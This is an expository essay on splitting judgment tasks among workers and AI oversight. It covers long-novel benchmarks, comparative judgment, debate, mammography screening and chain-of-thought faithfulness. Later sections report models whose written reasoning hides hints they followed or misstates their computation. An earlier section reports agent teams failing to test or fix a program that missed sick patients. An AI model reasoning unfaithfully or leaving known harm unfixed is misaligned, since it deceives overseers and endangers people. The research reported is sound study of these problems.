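Nobody knows a set of rules that each chapter could follow to make a whole novel suspenseful. An editor could require every chapter to end with an unanswered question, but 30 such endings in a row may tire the reader, and a careless hint in chapter 2 can give away the murderer without breaking the rule. Each chapter's effect depends on what the reader already knows, expects and is bored with. Style raises the same difficulty, since an elegant sentence may be in the wrong voice for the book.

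An overseer can still try the statistical version of the swap test on proposed conditions. If the novels that meet every condition include some that readers find gripping and some they find dull, someone should read the whole book.

Even consistency is only partly a matter of rules. *Lost in Stories* (2026) describes an automated checker for contradictions in long stories written by language models. The models made systematic errors, especially about facts and the order of events. But the checker counts every contradiction as an error, and an author may contradict an earlier chapter on purpose to set up a surprise ending. A worker who finds a contradiction may need to read the rest of the book to know whether it is a mistake.

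### Claims about whole books

A reader may find the name of a ship in a single sentence of a novel, but may need scenes from throughout the book to tell whether the captain ever forgives his brother. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) separates these cases in a benchmark called NoCha. People who had read recent novels wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, each with one true and one false claim about the same event or character. One sample true claim is that a character, despite her skills, can't work out what kind of portal a key opens.

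Each model received the whole book and one claim at a time, and got credit for a pair only if it judged both claims correctly. Random guessing would score 25%. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 55.8%. Other people who had read the same books judged a sample of 152 single claims and agreed with the original labels on 148.

For 121 of the pairs, readers recorded how much of the book someone would need. About 12% needed one or two sentences, 40% needed a longer passage and 48% needed the whole book. The models averaged 59.8% on pairs that needed one or two sentences and 41.6% on pairs that needed the whole book. The first group had only about 15 pairs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

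The researchers also tested GPT-4o with only the excerpts that a keyword search ranked most relevant. The table shows its results on about 350 pairs that it also judged with the full text.

| What GPT-4o received | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|
| 5 excerpts | 28.9% |
| 25 excerpts | 46.5% |
| 50 excerpts | 51.0% |
| Whole book | 58.2% |

Given five excerpts averaging 285 words each, the model did hardly better than guessing. A worker who sees only the passages that match a claim has a similar difficulty. The models' explanations were also often wrong even when their verdicts were right, so they could mislead an overseer who checked only the explanations.

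These models are now far behind the best, but reading the whole text still did better in later tests. *SagaScale* (2026) tested 12 models on questions about complete novels, which averaged more than 250,000 tokens in English and 320,000 in Chinese. Giving a model the full text could beat retrieving passages by a large margin. Letting the model search repeatedly overcame much of the weakness of a single search, perhaps because good follow-up questions depend on earlier answers. Most of the models struggled with such long texts, though Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, was an exception.

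In many trees, workers would summarize each chapter and pass the summaries up. Summarizing can damage the global property under review. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja, 2025) reports detecting at least 50% more plot holes, or events that break the logic of a story's own world, in models' summaries than in the original human stories. A worker at the top might then blame the author for a contradiction that a summarizer introduced, or miss one that a summarizer left out.

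A summary can also be faithful in every sentence and still give the wrong picture of a book. *Attention Flows* (2026) found that models' summaries of novels differ systematically from people's in style and in how they relate to the book's content. The benchmark *LongNovel* (2026) tests whether models can find errors in summaries of consecutive chapters, in stretches of about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. The chapters are kept in order so that finding an error would require comparing distant parts of the story.

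### Who tests the assembled program?

People can run a codebase, unlike a novel, so a test of the assembled program can reveal a global failure without anyone reading all the code. But someone has to choose the right test. In the payroll example, a test that first opens the file after removing Dana's access will pass, because the program has not yet stored an answer. To catch the failure, the test has to open the file both before and after removing access.

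A benchmark based on a large codebase doesn't necessarily test understanding of the whole. SWE-bench (2023) asks models to fix real problems in large open-source projects and checks the fixes with the projects' own tests. The reference fix changes fewer than two files on average. A good score is evidence that a model can find the right code and repair it, but weaker evidence that it could notice a failure like the payroll one, where no single file is wrong.

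*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when agents build the parts of a program separately. The program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating even 27 of the 100 test patients would bring the average to $1,445. The agents could not meet both goals, and the experiment measured which one they missed.

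In some runs a single agent wrote the whole program, and in others a manager agent divided the work into eight modules and gave each to a different coding agent. The coding agents shared a workspace but couldn't message one another. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the percentage of sepsis cases caught was 59 points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but one point for Sonnet 4.6 and five for Opus 4.1.

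The researchers attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for people's tendency to act less when others could act instead. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover harm, they were less likely to try to fix it. Staying within assigned modules left no agent in charge of the patients' safety here, though it is often sensible because an agent that rewrites other agents' work can cause harm too.

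Srinivasan and colleagues tried several ways of organizing the team. The table's first column of figures gives each arrangement's estimated gain over the ordinary team in the percentage of sepsis cases caught, across five Claude models. The second column gives the gain that remains after accounting for whether any agent tested the whole program, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain in points | Gain left |
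|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the safety document, which stated the requirements for the whole system, before dividing up the work. The document seems to have made the coders more cautious within their own modules, since it didn't lead to more testing. Using both the safety lead and the document was the most reliable arrangement. Having agents review one another's modules didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were instructed to consider the whole system.

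The testing, discovery and repair weren't assigned at random, so the second column of figures doesn't prove the cause. A more cautious run might both test more and treat more patients. A second task, a news recommender that had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views, gave weaker support. The same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview, which had the largest gap on sepsis, had the smallest on this task, at three points. An operator therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the same model working alone, or from one team task.

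In a tree, one worker should test the assembled result and have the authority to send back or change any part. A written statement of the global property helps, but in assume-guarantee reasoning someone must still check that the contracts fit together.

### Ranking essays by comparing them

Where nobody can state the conditions for quality, an overseer may have to rely on holistic verdicts. Comparative judgment makes such verdicts more dependable by asking many judges a simple question. Each judge reads two essays and says which is better, without giving marks. A program then finds the scores that best explain all the choices. In a common version, the probability that a judge prefers essay A, with score a, to essay B, with score b, is

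1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)).

Judges should prefer A about 73% of the time if its score is one point higher, and about 88% of the time if it is two points higher. The idea goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published a law of comparative judgment in 1927.

Comparing essays avoids the problem that some markers are stricter than others. Two markers may give the same essay 5 and 7 out of 10, but they can still agree that it is better than another. Analytic scoring, which gives separate marks for qualities such as organization and grammar, shows the student what to improve. But those marks still depend on how strict the marker is, and the total leaves out any quality without its own mark.

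Verhavert and colleagues pooled 49 comparative assessments in *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (2019). Reliability measures how far the differences between scores reflect stable differences rather than chance, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reaching 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per essay, and reaching 0.90 took 26 to 37. Comparing each of 100 essays 12 times takes 600 comparisons, since each comparison involves two essays. Comparing every possible pair would take 4,950.

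Comparative judgment is not always faster than analytic scoring. If an analytic marker takes six minutes per essay, two markers take 20 hours in total to mark 100 essays each. If one marker's totals have a reliability of 0.55, averaging the two markers' totals raises it to about 0.71. At two minutes per comparison, 600 comparisons also take 20 hours. These figures are illustrative, so anyone choosing between the methods should time both on their own sample.

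A reliable ranking can still be wrong, for example if all the judges prefer longer essays. Reported reliability can also be too high when a program pairs essays with similar scores so far. In simulations, Tom Bramley found that this pairing can make the ranking look reliable even when judges choose at random.

This method is consistent with the evidence in favour of formulas, because a formula combines the judges' choices. The tree divides up the comparisons, and each worker reads two complete essays. That is practical for essays of a page or two, but with novels that take ten hours each to read, a judge would need 20 hours for a first comparison, and a model would need enough context for two books.

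### Choosing between research plans

Research proposals are short enough to compare, but their quality depends on how the question, the method and the state of the field fit together. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models make the same choices between AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and four researchers from a group of ten scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

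Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. After discussion, they agreed 68% of the time when a researcher was strongly confident in the judgment. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%. These percentages overstate how well experts would agree about ordinary proposals, because the benchmark contains only clear cases.

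Baig and colleagues also analysed recordings of the discussions to find out why researchers disagreed:

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know relevant earlier work | 9% |
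| The text confused both researchers | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered its prompt | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Small, separate checks could deal with misreadings, unknown earlier work and confusing text, which together account for about a third of the disagreements. Different expectations and weights account for 44%. Splitting the judgment would show where the researchers differ on these, but not who is right.

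The best model, Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice 60% of the time. The others, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, were close to chance, although those two were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so small differences between models mean little.

Some of the models' errors came from giving too much weight to one part of the task, how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it. Like the researchers, the models had instructions not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it did much worse than chance on the other 18. Changing the order of two proposals could also shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Fable 5 did about as well when it scored proposals one at a time (58%) as when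 it compared them, so it gained little of the advantage that essay markers get from direct comparison.

A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes reading and discussing each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Fable 5 might do better with more effort, since it scored only 48% at its lowest effort setting. The benchmark also has no record of which proposals would have led to good research, so it measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong.

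Models do much better when they can run experiments and learn from the results. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models received eight fixed research problems and designed experiments one after another, while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, matched the best human attempts with less than half the experimental computing (a factor of 2.3, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37). The model could correct a poor first idea after seeing it fail, whereas the judges in TASTE had to predict which idea would work.

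Someone also has to choose the problem. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. A tree could therefore assign study design to a model and use experiments to correct it, while people who know the field compare the candidate questions as wholes.

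## Recognizing patterns when each worker sees only a fragment

A photograph of the night sky may contain ten billion pixels, so workers with a context limit would each have to examine a small patch. Adding up their counts may be enough to estimate the number of stars, but their reports may not be enough to tell whether a faint ring of gas is unbroken.

### A weighted vote can't tell whether a figure is connected

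In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) studied machines that classify black figures on a white background. Many detectors each compute something about part of the figure. The machine then multiplies each result by a weight, adds the products and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. The weighted sum is the same kind of linear formula that often outperforms experts at combining cues.

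Such a machine can decide some properties of the whole figure, such as whether it is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes. A figure is convex if no white point lies on a straight line between two black ones, so detectors that each check three points are enough to test for it. But the three points may be far apart, and a grid of 100 × 100 squares has about 167 billion sets of three.

A figure is connected if one can get from any black point to any other without crossing white. Minsky and Papert proved that a weighted vote among detectors can't decide whether a figure is connected if each detector sees only points within a fixed distance of one another. The proof needs only four figures, each with three long horizontal bars, one above another. At the left end, a short upright joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one, and a second upright does the same at the right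 end.

| Left upright joins the middle bar to | Right upright joins it to | Connected? |
|---|---|---|
| Top bar | Top bar | No, the bottom bar is loose |
| Bottom bar | Top bar | Yes |
| Top bar | Bottom bar | Yes |
| Bottom bar | Bottom bar | No, the top bar is loose |

The bars are several times longer than the range of any detector, so no detector covers both ends. Suppose the total for the first figure is 1 below the threshold. Moving the left upright connects the figure, so the detectors near that end must add more than 1, say 2. Moving only the right upright must also add more than 1, say 2. When both uprights move, the detectors at each end receive the same input as when only that end's upright moved, so together they add 4. The total is then 3 above the threshold, and the machine wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected.

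Other numbers give the same result. If T is the total minus the threshold, then

T(both moved) = T(left moved) + T(right moved) − T(neither moved).

The first two terms on the right must be positive and the third can't be, so T(both moved) is always positive. Using more detectors, cleverer ones or longer training doesn't change this. Letting detectors take input from distant points helps only if they can take input from a lot of them. Minsky and Papert found that on a 100 × 100 grid whose opposite edges join up, some detectors would need input from many hundreds of points each.

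The difficulty with these four figures comes from adding up the workers' reports. Their communication complexity is tiny, because one worker can report the position of the left upright in one bit, another can do the same for the right, and someone can check whether the two differ. But a weighted sum can't express "exactly one of these", because whether each report counts for or against the conclusion depends on the other, as with the creamy courses at the dinner.

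### Passing labels between neighbours

Workers can decide whether any figure is connected if they exchange information with their neighbours before the vote, for example when each worker has one square of the 100 × 100 grid.

1. Every worker with a black square writes a different number on it.
2. In each round, these workers look at the black squares that share a side with theirs. If the smallest number there is lower than their own, they copy it.
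3. When a round changes nothing, each worker reports whether their square still has its original number.

The smallest number in each separate piece spreads until it fills the piece, so exactly one square per piece keeps its original number. Counting the squares that report keeping their number gives the number of pieces, and the figure is connected if the total is 1.

This method can be slow because a number moves only one square per round. A straight bar across the grid takes up to 99 rounds. A path that winds along every second row has 5,049 squares and can take 5,048 rounds. A tree that merges neighbouring patches in pairs takes only 14 levels, but the reports get longer. Each report must describe which black squares along the patch's edges are connected inside the patch, and whether the patch contains a piece that doesn't reach those edges. When the last two halves of the grid meet,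 each report has to cover 100 squares along the cut.

A single worker could also trace the figure from square to square. Minsky and Papert point out that independent detectors have to compute everything, even if only a tiny fraction of it matters, while a sequential process can use each result to decide where to look next.

All these methods are sensitive to small mistakes, because one misread square can break a path or close a gap. If workers misread one square in 10,000, they have about a 60% chance of reading all 5,049 squares of the winding path correctly.

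### Photographs recognized from small patches

Many photographs are easier to judge from pieces than Minsky and Papert's figures are. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tried a weighted vote on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was then a standard test of image recognition. Their system, BagNet, uses a neural network to estimate how strongly each small patch of a picture supports each possible label. It then averages these estimates across the picture, ignoring where the patches were.

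The pictures were 224 by 224 pixels. With patches 17 pixels across, or about 0.6% of the picture, the BagNet's top five labels included the correct one 80.5% of the time. That matched AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012 that processed whole pictures. With patches 33 pixels across, or about 2.2% of the picture, accuracy was 87.6%.

A beak or a few typewriter keys can be enough to identify an object, and several patches of the image usually contain useful evidence. Misjudging one patch therefore matters much less than misreading one square in a winding path. When Brendel and Bethge reduced each patch's evidence to a yes or no, accuracy fell by only three or four percentage points at the best cut-offs.

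But the BagNets also relied on clues that had little to do with the object. They often recognized a tench, a large fish, by the fingers in front of a greenish background, because people tend to photograph a tench while holding it up. One mistook a cleaver for a Granny Smith apple because the picture included green cucumber. The researchers could find such shortcuts easily because they could see how much each patch contributed to the total. A system that adds up patches would also find more evidence of a bicycle in five loose wheels than in a whole bicycle.

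The high scores therefore show only that fragments are enough for most of ImageNet, not that they are enough to recognize a tench. Brendel and Bethge concluded that the benchmark didn't require networks to learn how the parts of an object fit together. They also tested VGG-16, an ordinary network that processed whole pictures, on images scrambled in a way that kept the local textures. Its accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found many of these images much harder to recognize. Networks with more layers made more use of relations between distant parts.

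Someone who wants to split a visual task can check whether patches are enough by training a patch-only system on solved cases and comparing it with one that sees the whole image. If the scores are close, the patches contain most of the evidence needed for those cases. The next step is to try cases, such as a tench in a river, that lack the usual surroundings. A low score from the patch-only system is harder to interpret, since a better way of combining the patches might still work.

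### Whole faces and half-second glimpses

People sometimes can't help combining the parts of a picture, as the composite face effect shows. *From Global-to-Local?* describes the original experiment, in which people saw the top half of one famous face joined to the bottom half of another. They took longer to name the person in the top half when the halves lined up than when the bottom half was shifted sideways. The aligned halves look like a new person. Later experiments found a similar effect when people judged whether the top halves of two strangers' faces were the same.

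According to *The composite face effect is robust against perceptual misfit*, combining the parts of a face helps people recognize it efficiently but makes it harder to judge one part and ignore the rest. A worker judging the top half of a face should therefore do better if they see only that half. Experts often have the same difficulty judging parts of other objects they know well. So an overseer who wants an expert's opinion of a single part should cover up the rest, but should show the whole face to someone who has to identify it.

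Radiologists can also form an impression of a whole mammogram before they have time to search it. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 23 radiologists mammograms for half a second each. Some images showed the healthy breast of a woman with cancer in the other one, and others had been taken before a later cancer was visible. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk*, used similar images and found that radiologists did better than chance and better than untrained people, though the signal was weak. Unlimited viewing time made no consistent difference.

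A worker who searched one patch of a healthy breast for a tumour would correctly report that there was none. The radiologists must have used some other sign, and unlike the bump that chick sexers look at, it has no known location. The task might still be possible to split. A BagNet could add the sign up from patches if it is a slight difference in texture throughout the breast, but would miss it if it depends on how distant areas relate to one another. The glimpse experiments don't settle which kind of sign the radiologists used.

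A single radiologist's glimpse is also unreliable. *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* reports that 39 radiologists judged the same mammograms twice, viewing each for half a second. On a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, only 13 reached 0.6, the minimum standard, and none reached 0.75. Agreement between different radiologists was 0.31. If that figure applies to single readers and their errors are independent, averaging ten readers' judgments would raise it to about 0.82.

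First impressions of a mammogram may still be worth recording. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence* reports that they add information to what people or machines find through detailed inspection. One of its experiments used difficult cases, including 19 with cancers that one of the two original readers had missed. A formula could therefore combine the average first impression with the results of a detailed search.

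### Six pixels chosen by two debaters

When a judge sees only a few fragments, the choice of fragments matters a great deal. Irving and colleagues tested this in 2018 with pictures of handwritten digits. They trained a neural network, the judge, to recognize a digit from four or six randomly chosen pixels that contained ink. Then two debaters who could see the whole digit each named an answer, one correct and one wrong, and took turns revealing a pixel. The judge chose the answer that better fitted the revealed pixels.

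| Pixels revealed | Chosen at random | Debate, liar may change answer | Debate, liar must stick to one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column counts a success only if the correct digit won against all nine wrong ones, so the improvement doesn't come from giving the judge only two options.

Suppose the digit is a 7 and the liar says it is a 1. Most of the ink in a 7 could also belong to a 1, so a random pixel often doesn't help the judge much. The honest debater can reveal a pixel at the far left of the top bar, where a 1 has no ink. The liar can't fake pixels, so they have to find real ones that fit a 1 better than a 7. If the liar doesn't have to stick to one answer, they can switch to making the digit look like a 9.

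The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. A 5, for example, was fairly easy to pass off as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this happened because debaters could reveal only pixels with ink, so the honest debater couldn't point to the gap that an 8 would have filled. Workers who report only what they find create the same problem for any judge who needs to know what is missing.

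This experiment split up only the judging. Both debaters saw the entire digit, and they chose each pixel by searching through thousands of continuations and testing them on the judge itself. The result is good evidence that workers who see everything can help a much weaker worker check their answer, but it is little evidence about a tree of workers in which nobody sees everything.

Irving and colleagues also tried a version with people, who debated whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog and could each reveal one pixel. The honest player usually won, but the games were informal. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that earlier debates about texts, which lasted one or two turns, had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. Debate did improve accuracy in the paper's own experiments, where debaters could quote the text and judges could ask questions between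 turns.

### What current models miss in pictures

Giving the whole picture to one model avoids having to combine fragments, but the model may misperceive it. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all four variants correctly on every attempt.

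Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, adds that 31% of the wrong answers involved a position, direction or path and 23% involved miscounting objects. Since 58% of the questions included an image, the models got those wrong at least about twice as often as the others. The mix of errors partly reflects how the researchers chose the questions, because they kept only those based on ones that some model had already got wrong. But *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer, also showed consistent weaknesses in models' perception.

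Extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols, possibly because a model misperceives something early on and then reasons from its mistake. *ThinkWise* (2026) suggests this explanation after finding that some small models trained to reason at length were less accurate than its own method, despite writing answers three to eight times as long. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on questions that call for visual intuition. It attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring something the picture doesn't show, such as objects hidden behind an obstacle, and only 5% to reasoning. If a hundred workers reason from one worker's description of a picture, they can do little about mistakes in that description.

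Looking more often doesn't reliably help either. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on 161 tasks involving scientific images and gave them tools for inspecting the images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same, 60% against 59%. Because the models differ, the comparison doesn't show how either would have scored if it had used the tools more or less.

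Counting is one visual task that may be worth splitting. Each worker could count the mugs in one tile of a picture. A mug would belong to the tile containing its lowest point, so that two workers don't both count a mug that crosses a border. Each worker would need to see a little beyond the tile to apply this rule. Kelly and colleagues tested models on whole questions, so their results don't show whether splitting the count would improve accuracy.

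Models are better than people at some visual judgments. *FlowBench* (2026) reports that on questions about real scenes, such as which object is closer, GPT-6 Astra was right 94.2% of the time and people 87.2%. In simulated scenes, people did better than every model not specially trained for the task. People and models answered different questions, so the comparison is rough. But a model's skill, like an expert's, varies by task, so an overseer should test it on the exact task before letting it judge pictures unsupervised.

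### Whole mammograms read by AI and radiologists

A trial in Sweden tested a different division of labour, in which each reader could see the whole mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women. Half were randomly assigned to ordinary screening, where two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, according to Lund University, an AI system's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the system marked suspicious findings for them.

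| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, as a share of all cancers | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

In earlier results from the trial, AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44% (AuntMinnieEurope, *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*).

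The last row of the table represents about 82 women with AI and 93 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Given those counts, the percentages in the first row mean that screening found roughly 340 cancers with AI and 260 without. Most of the improvement in that row therefore comes from finding about 80 more cancers, rather than from fewer turning up later. Some of the additional cancers may have been growing too slowly to ever cause harm. The trial is still strong evidence that AI can replace part of the second reading without missing more cancers.

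It also supports leaving perception to workers who see the whole picture, as long as there is more than one of them. The AI system directed the radiologists' attention, much as the debaters directed the judge's, but the radiologists could still look at everything else. The trial can't show whether workers with one patch each would have done worse, because no group was screened that way. It also doesn't separate the benefit of the marks from the benefit of the risk scores.

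Screening also provides the feedback needed to judge whether such readers can be trusted. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, Sweden invites most eligible women back every one and a half to two years, so hospitals can learn about many of the cancers their readers missed, even if no reader could explain what they had seen.

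## Models as workers: intuition hidden inside each step

An AI system that reads mammograms can improve screening without giving a reason that a radiologist could check. If models replace people in a tree, every worker may give useful answers without reasons that a person could check. A person with fifteen minutes to read a contract can use her common sense and whatever law she knows, but a model has learned from more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and it can take in the whole contract and several similar ones at once.

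Using models as workers solves some cases that looked hopeless for short-lived human workers. People who each translate three words of a French page can't tell whether a woman caught a fly or took offence, but a model can translate the whole page in one step. If a step in the tree depends on whether a clause is unusual, a model can judge that without anyone writing down what makes a clause unusual.

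Intuition remains inside each step when the workers are models. Ought's original reason for splitting tasks was that people can supervise explicit steps. But if a worker's whole reply is "this clause is risky", people can see from the record that the tree used this judgment, but not what the judgment rests on. Harth's point in *Intuition* that people can't observe most of their own thinking applies to these workers too. And because copies of a model share its blind spots, the judgments of a thousand workers may amount to only one independent opinion.

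### Supervising the process

Ought calls a system process-based if people can understand how it divides a task and can supervise the steps directly. Developers of an outcome-based system train it as a whole and supervise only its final results.

*Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach et al., 2023) gives two reasons to supervise a model's reasoning process. First, a long-range forecast is only as good as its assumptions and evidence, so feedback has to cover the reasoning behind it. Second, grading only results rewards a model for exploiting gaps in the grading, which could include deceiving its users.

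Training on outcomes can also change what a step's output means. Suppose a tree of models advises a town on which old footbridges to close. One worker reports from photographs how badly the cables have rusted, another assesses the foundations, and a third weighs the reports. If developers train all three only on whether the final advice was right, the first worker may learn to report deep rust whenever a photograph shows cracked foundations, because that also leads to the right advice. Someone reading that report would still take it as a description of the cables, even though it partly reflects the state of the foundations.

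Reppert and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison on mathematical word problems, in which Uesato and colleagues found that feedback on each step made the reasoning more accurate but required more labelling than feedback on outcomes. Reppert and colleagues expected outcome-based training to perform better unless someone built better tools for supervising the process.

### Two experiments from 2023

Reppert and colleagues at Ought built trees of model calls to answer questions about scientific papers. When a tree gave wrong answers, a person looked through its record, found the failed step, and rewrote it or split it further. One task was to say whether a medical trial had used a placebo and, if so, to describe it. The original program answered from the single paragraph it ranked as most relevant. In all 14 trials it misclassified, it had missed the clearest statement that there was a placebo.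 The final tree applied the question to each paragraph separately and combined the answers.

| Method | Was there a placebo? (48 cases) | What was it? (20 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 71% | 25% |
| Final tree | 98% | 65% |
| Keyword rule | 94% | 10% |

The keyword rule looked for words such as "placebo" and "open-label". It almost matched the tree on the first question, so that question needed little judgment. The record also showed that one branch of the tree contributed almost nothing. In that branch, workers followed the researchers' own way of thinking by describing each group of patients and deciding whether it had received a placebo. Nearly all of the improvement on this question came from the paragraph-by-paragraph answers instead. So a tree can contain sensible, readable reasoning that hardly affects its answer.

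*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) measured how much a model's written reasoning affects its answers. Models often write out their reasoning before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached the answer. The experiment used 1,200 multiple-choice questions to compare an ordinary chain of thought with two kinds of decomposition, in which the model broke a question into subquestions and answered them either in one context or in separate ones. For example, to decide whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, the model asked when each band formed, got 1996 and 2004, and compared the dates.

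| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Separate contexts protected against the user's suggestion because the workers answering the subquestions didn't receive it. The final call included it, which may explain the remaining loss. Accuracy was about four points lower than with a chain of thought, probably in part because some subquestions made no sense without the original question.

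Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model, from the Claude 1.3 generation. Their results are good evidence that its final answers depended on the written subanswers, especially with separate contexts. They don't show where the subanswers came from. The worker that answered "1996" drew on something it had learned in training, and the written record can't show how it retrieved the date.

### When the stated steps differ from the computation

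In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced a step of this size inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, and described on the research website Transformer Circuits Thread how the model adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. A parallel path determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

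The researchers think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add numbers differently. The school method is still a good reason to believe the answer, since anyone can use it to check that 36 + 59 is 95, but it doesn't describe what the model did. This does little harm with sums. With a verdict such as "this clause is risky", a reader may have no other way to check the answer and may trust it because the explanation sounds plausible.

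The researchers also examined reasoning that the model wrote before it answered. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model actually calculated it. Another problem required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the model can't calculate that cosine directly. The user had suggested an answer of 4, and the model worked backwards from it, writing that the cosine was 0.8 because 5 × 0.8 is 4. When the researchers suggested other answers, the written steps changed to match.

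Tracing can sometimes find readable steps inside what looks like an intuition. Given a pregnant woman's symptoms, the model had to choose one more symptom to ask about, and it chose visual disturbances. It had internally represented preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model chose decreased appetite instead, which fits a different diagnosis. But the researchers selected examples where the method worked, and they say that in many other cases it gave no satisfactory explanation.

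In a larger test, also from 2025, Anthropic examined only the text that models wrote. It added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured answer A. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so the models weren't leaving it out to save space. In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for following wrong hints. The models learned to follow them more than 99% of the time, but in most of the test settings they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

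Anthropic notes that the questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning, and that a model may find it harder to hide its real reasons on a task that does. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to look for arguments for A, and the model might then choose A because it found a good one. Newer models still follow such hints, though less often when the hint is wrong.

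### How much a model can do without writing

A worker has less room to hide its reasoning if it can do only a little computation without writing. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without a readable step. Only steps that must happen one after another count towards the length. If 512 people add up 1,024 numbers in pairs, they finish in ten rounds, so the depth is ten even though they do 1,023 additions. An ordinary language model has a fixed number of layers, so a long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text it writes.

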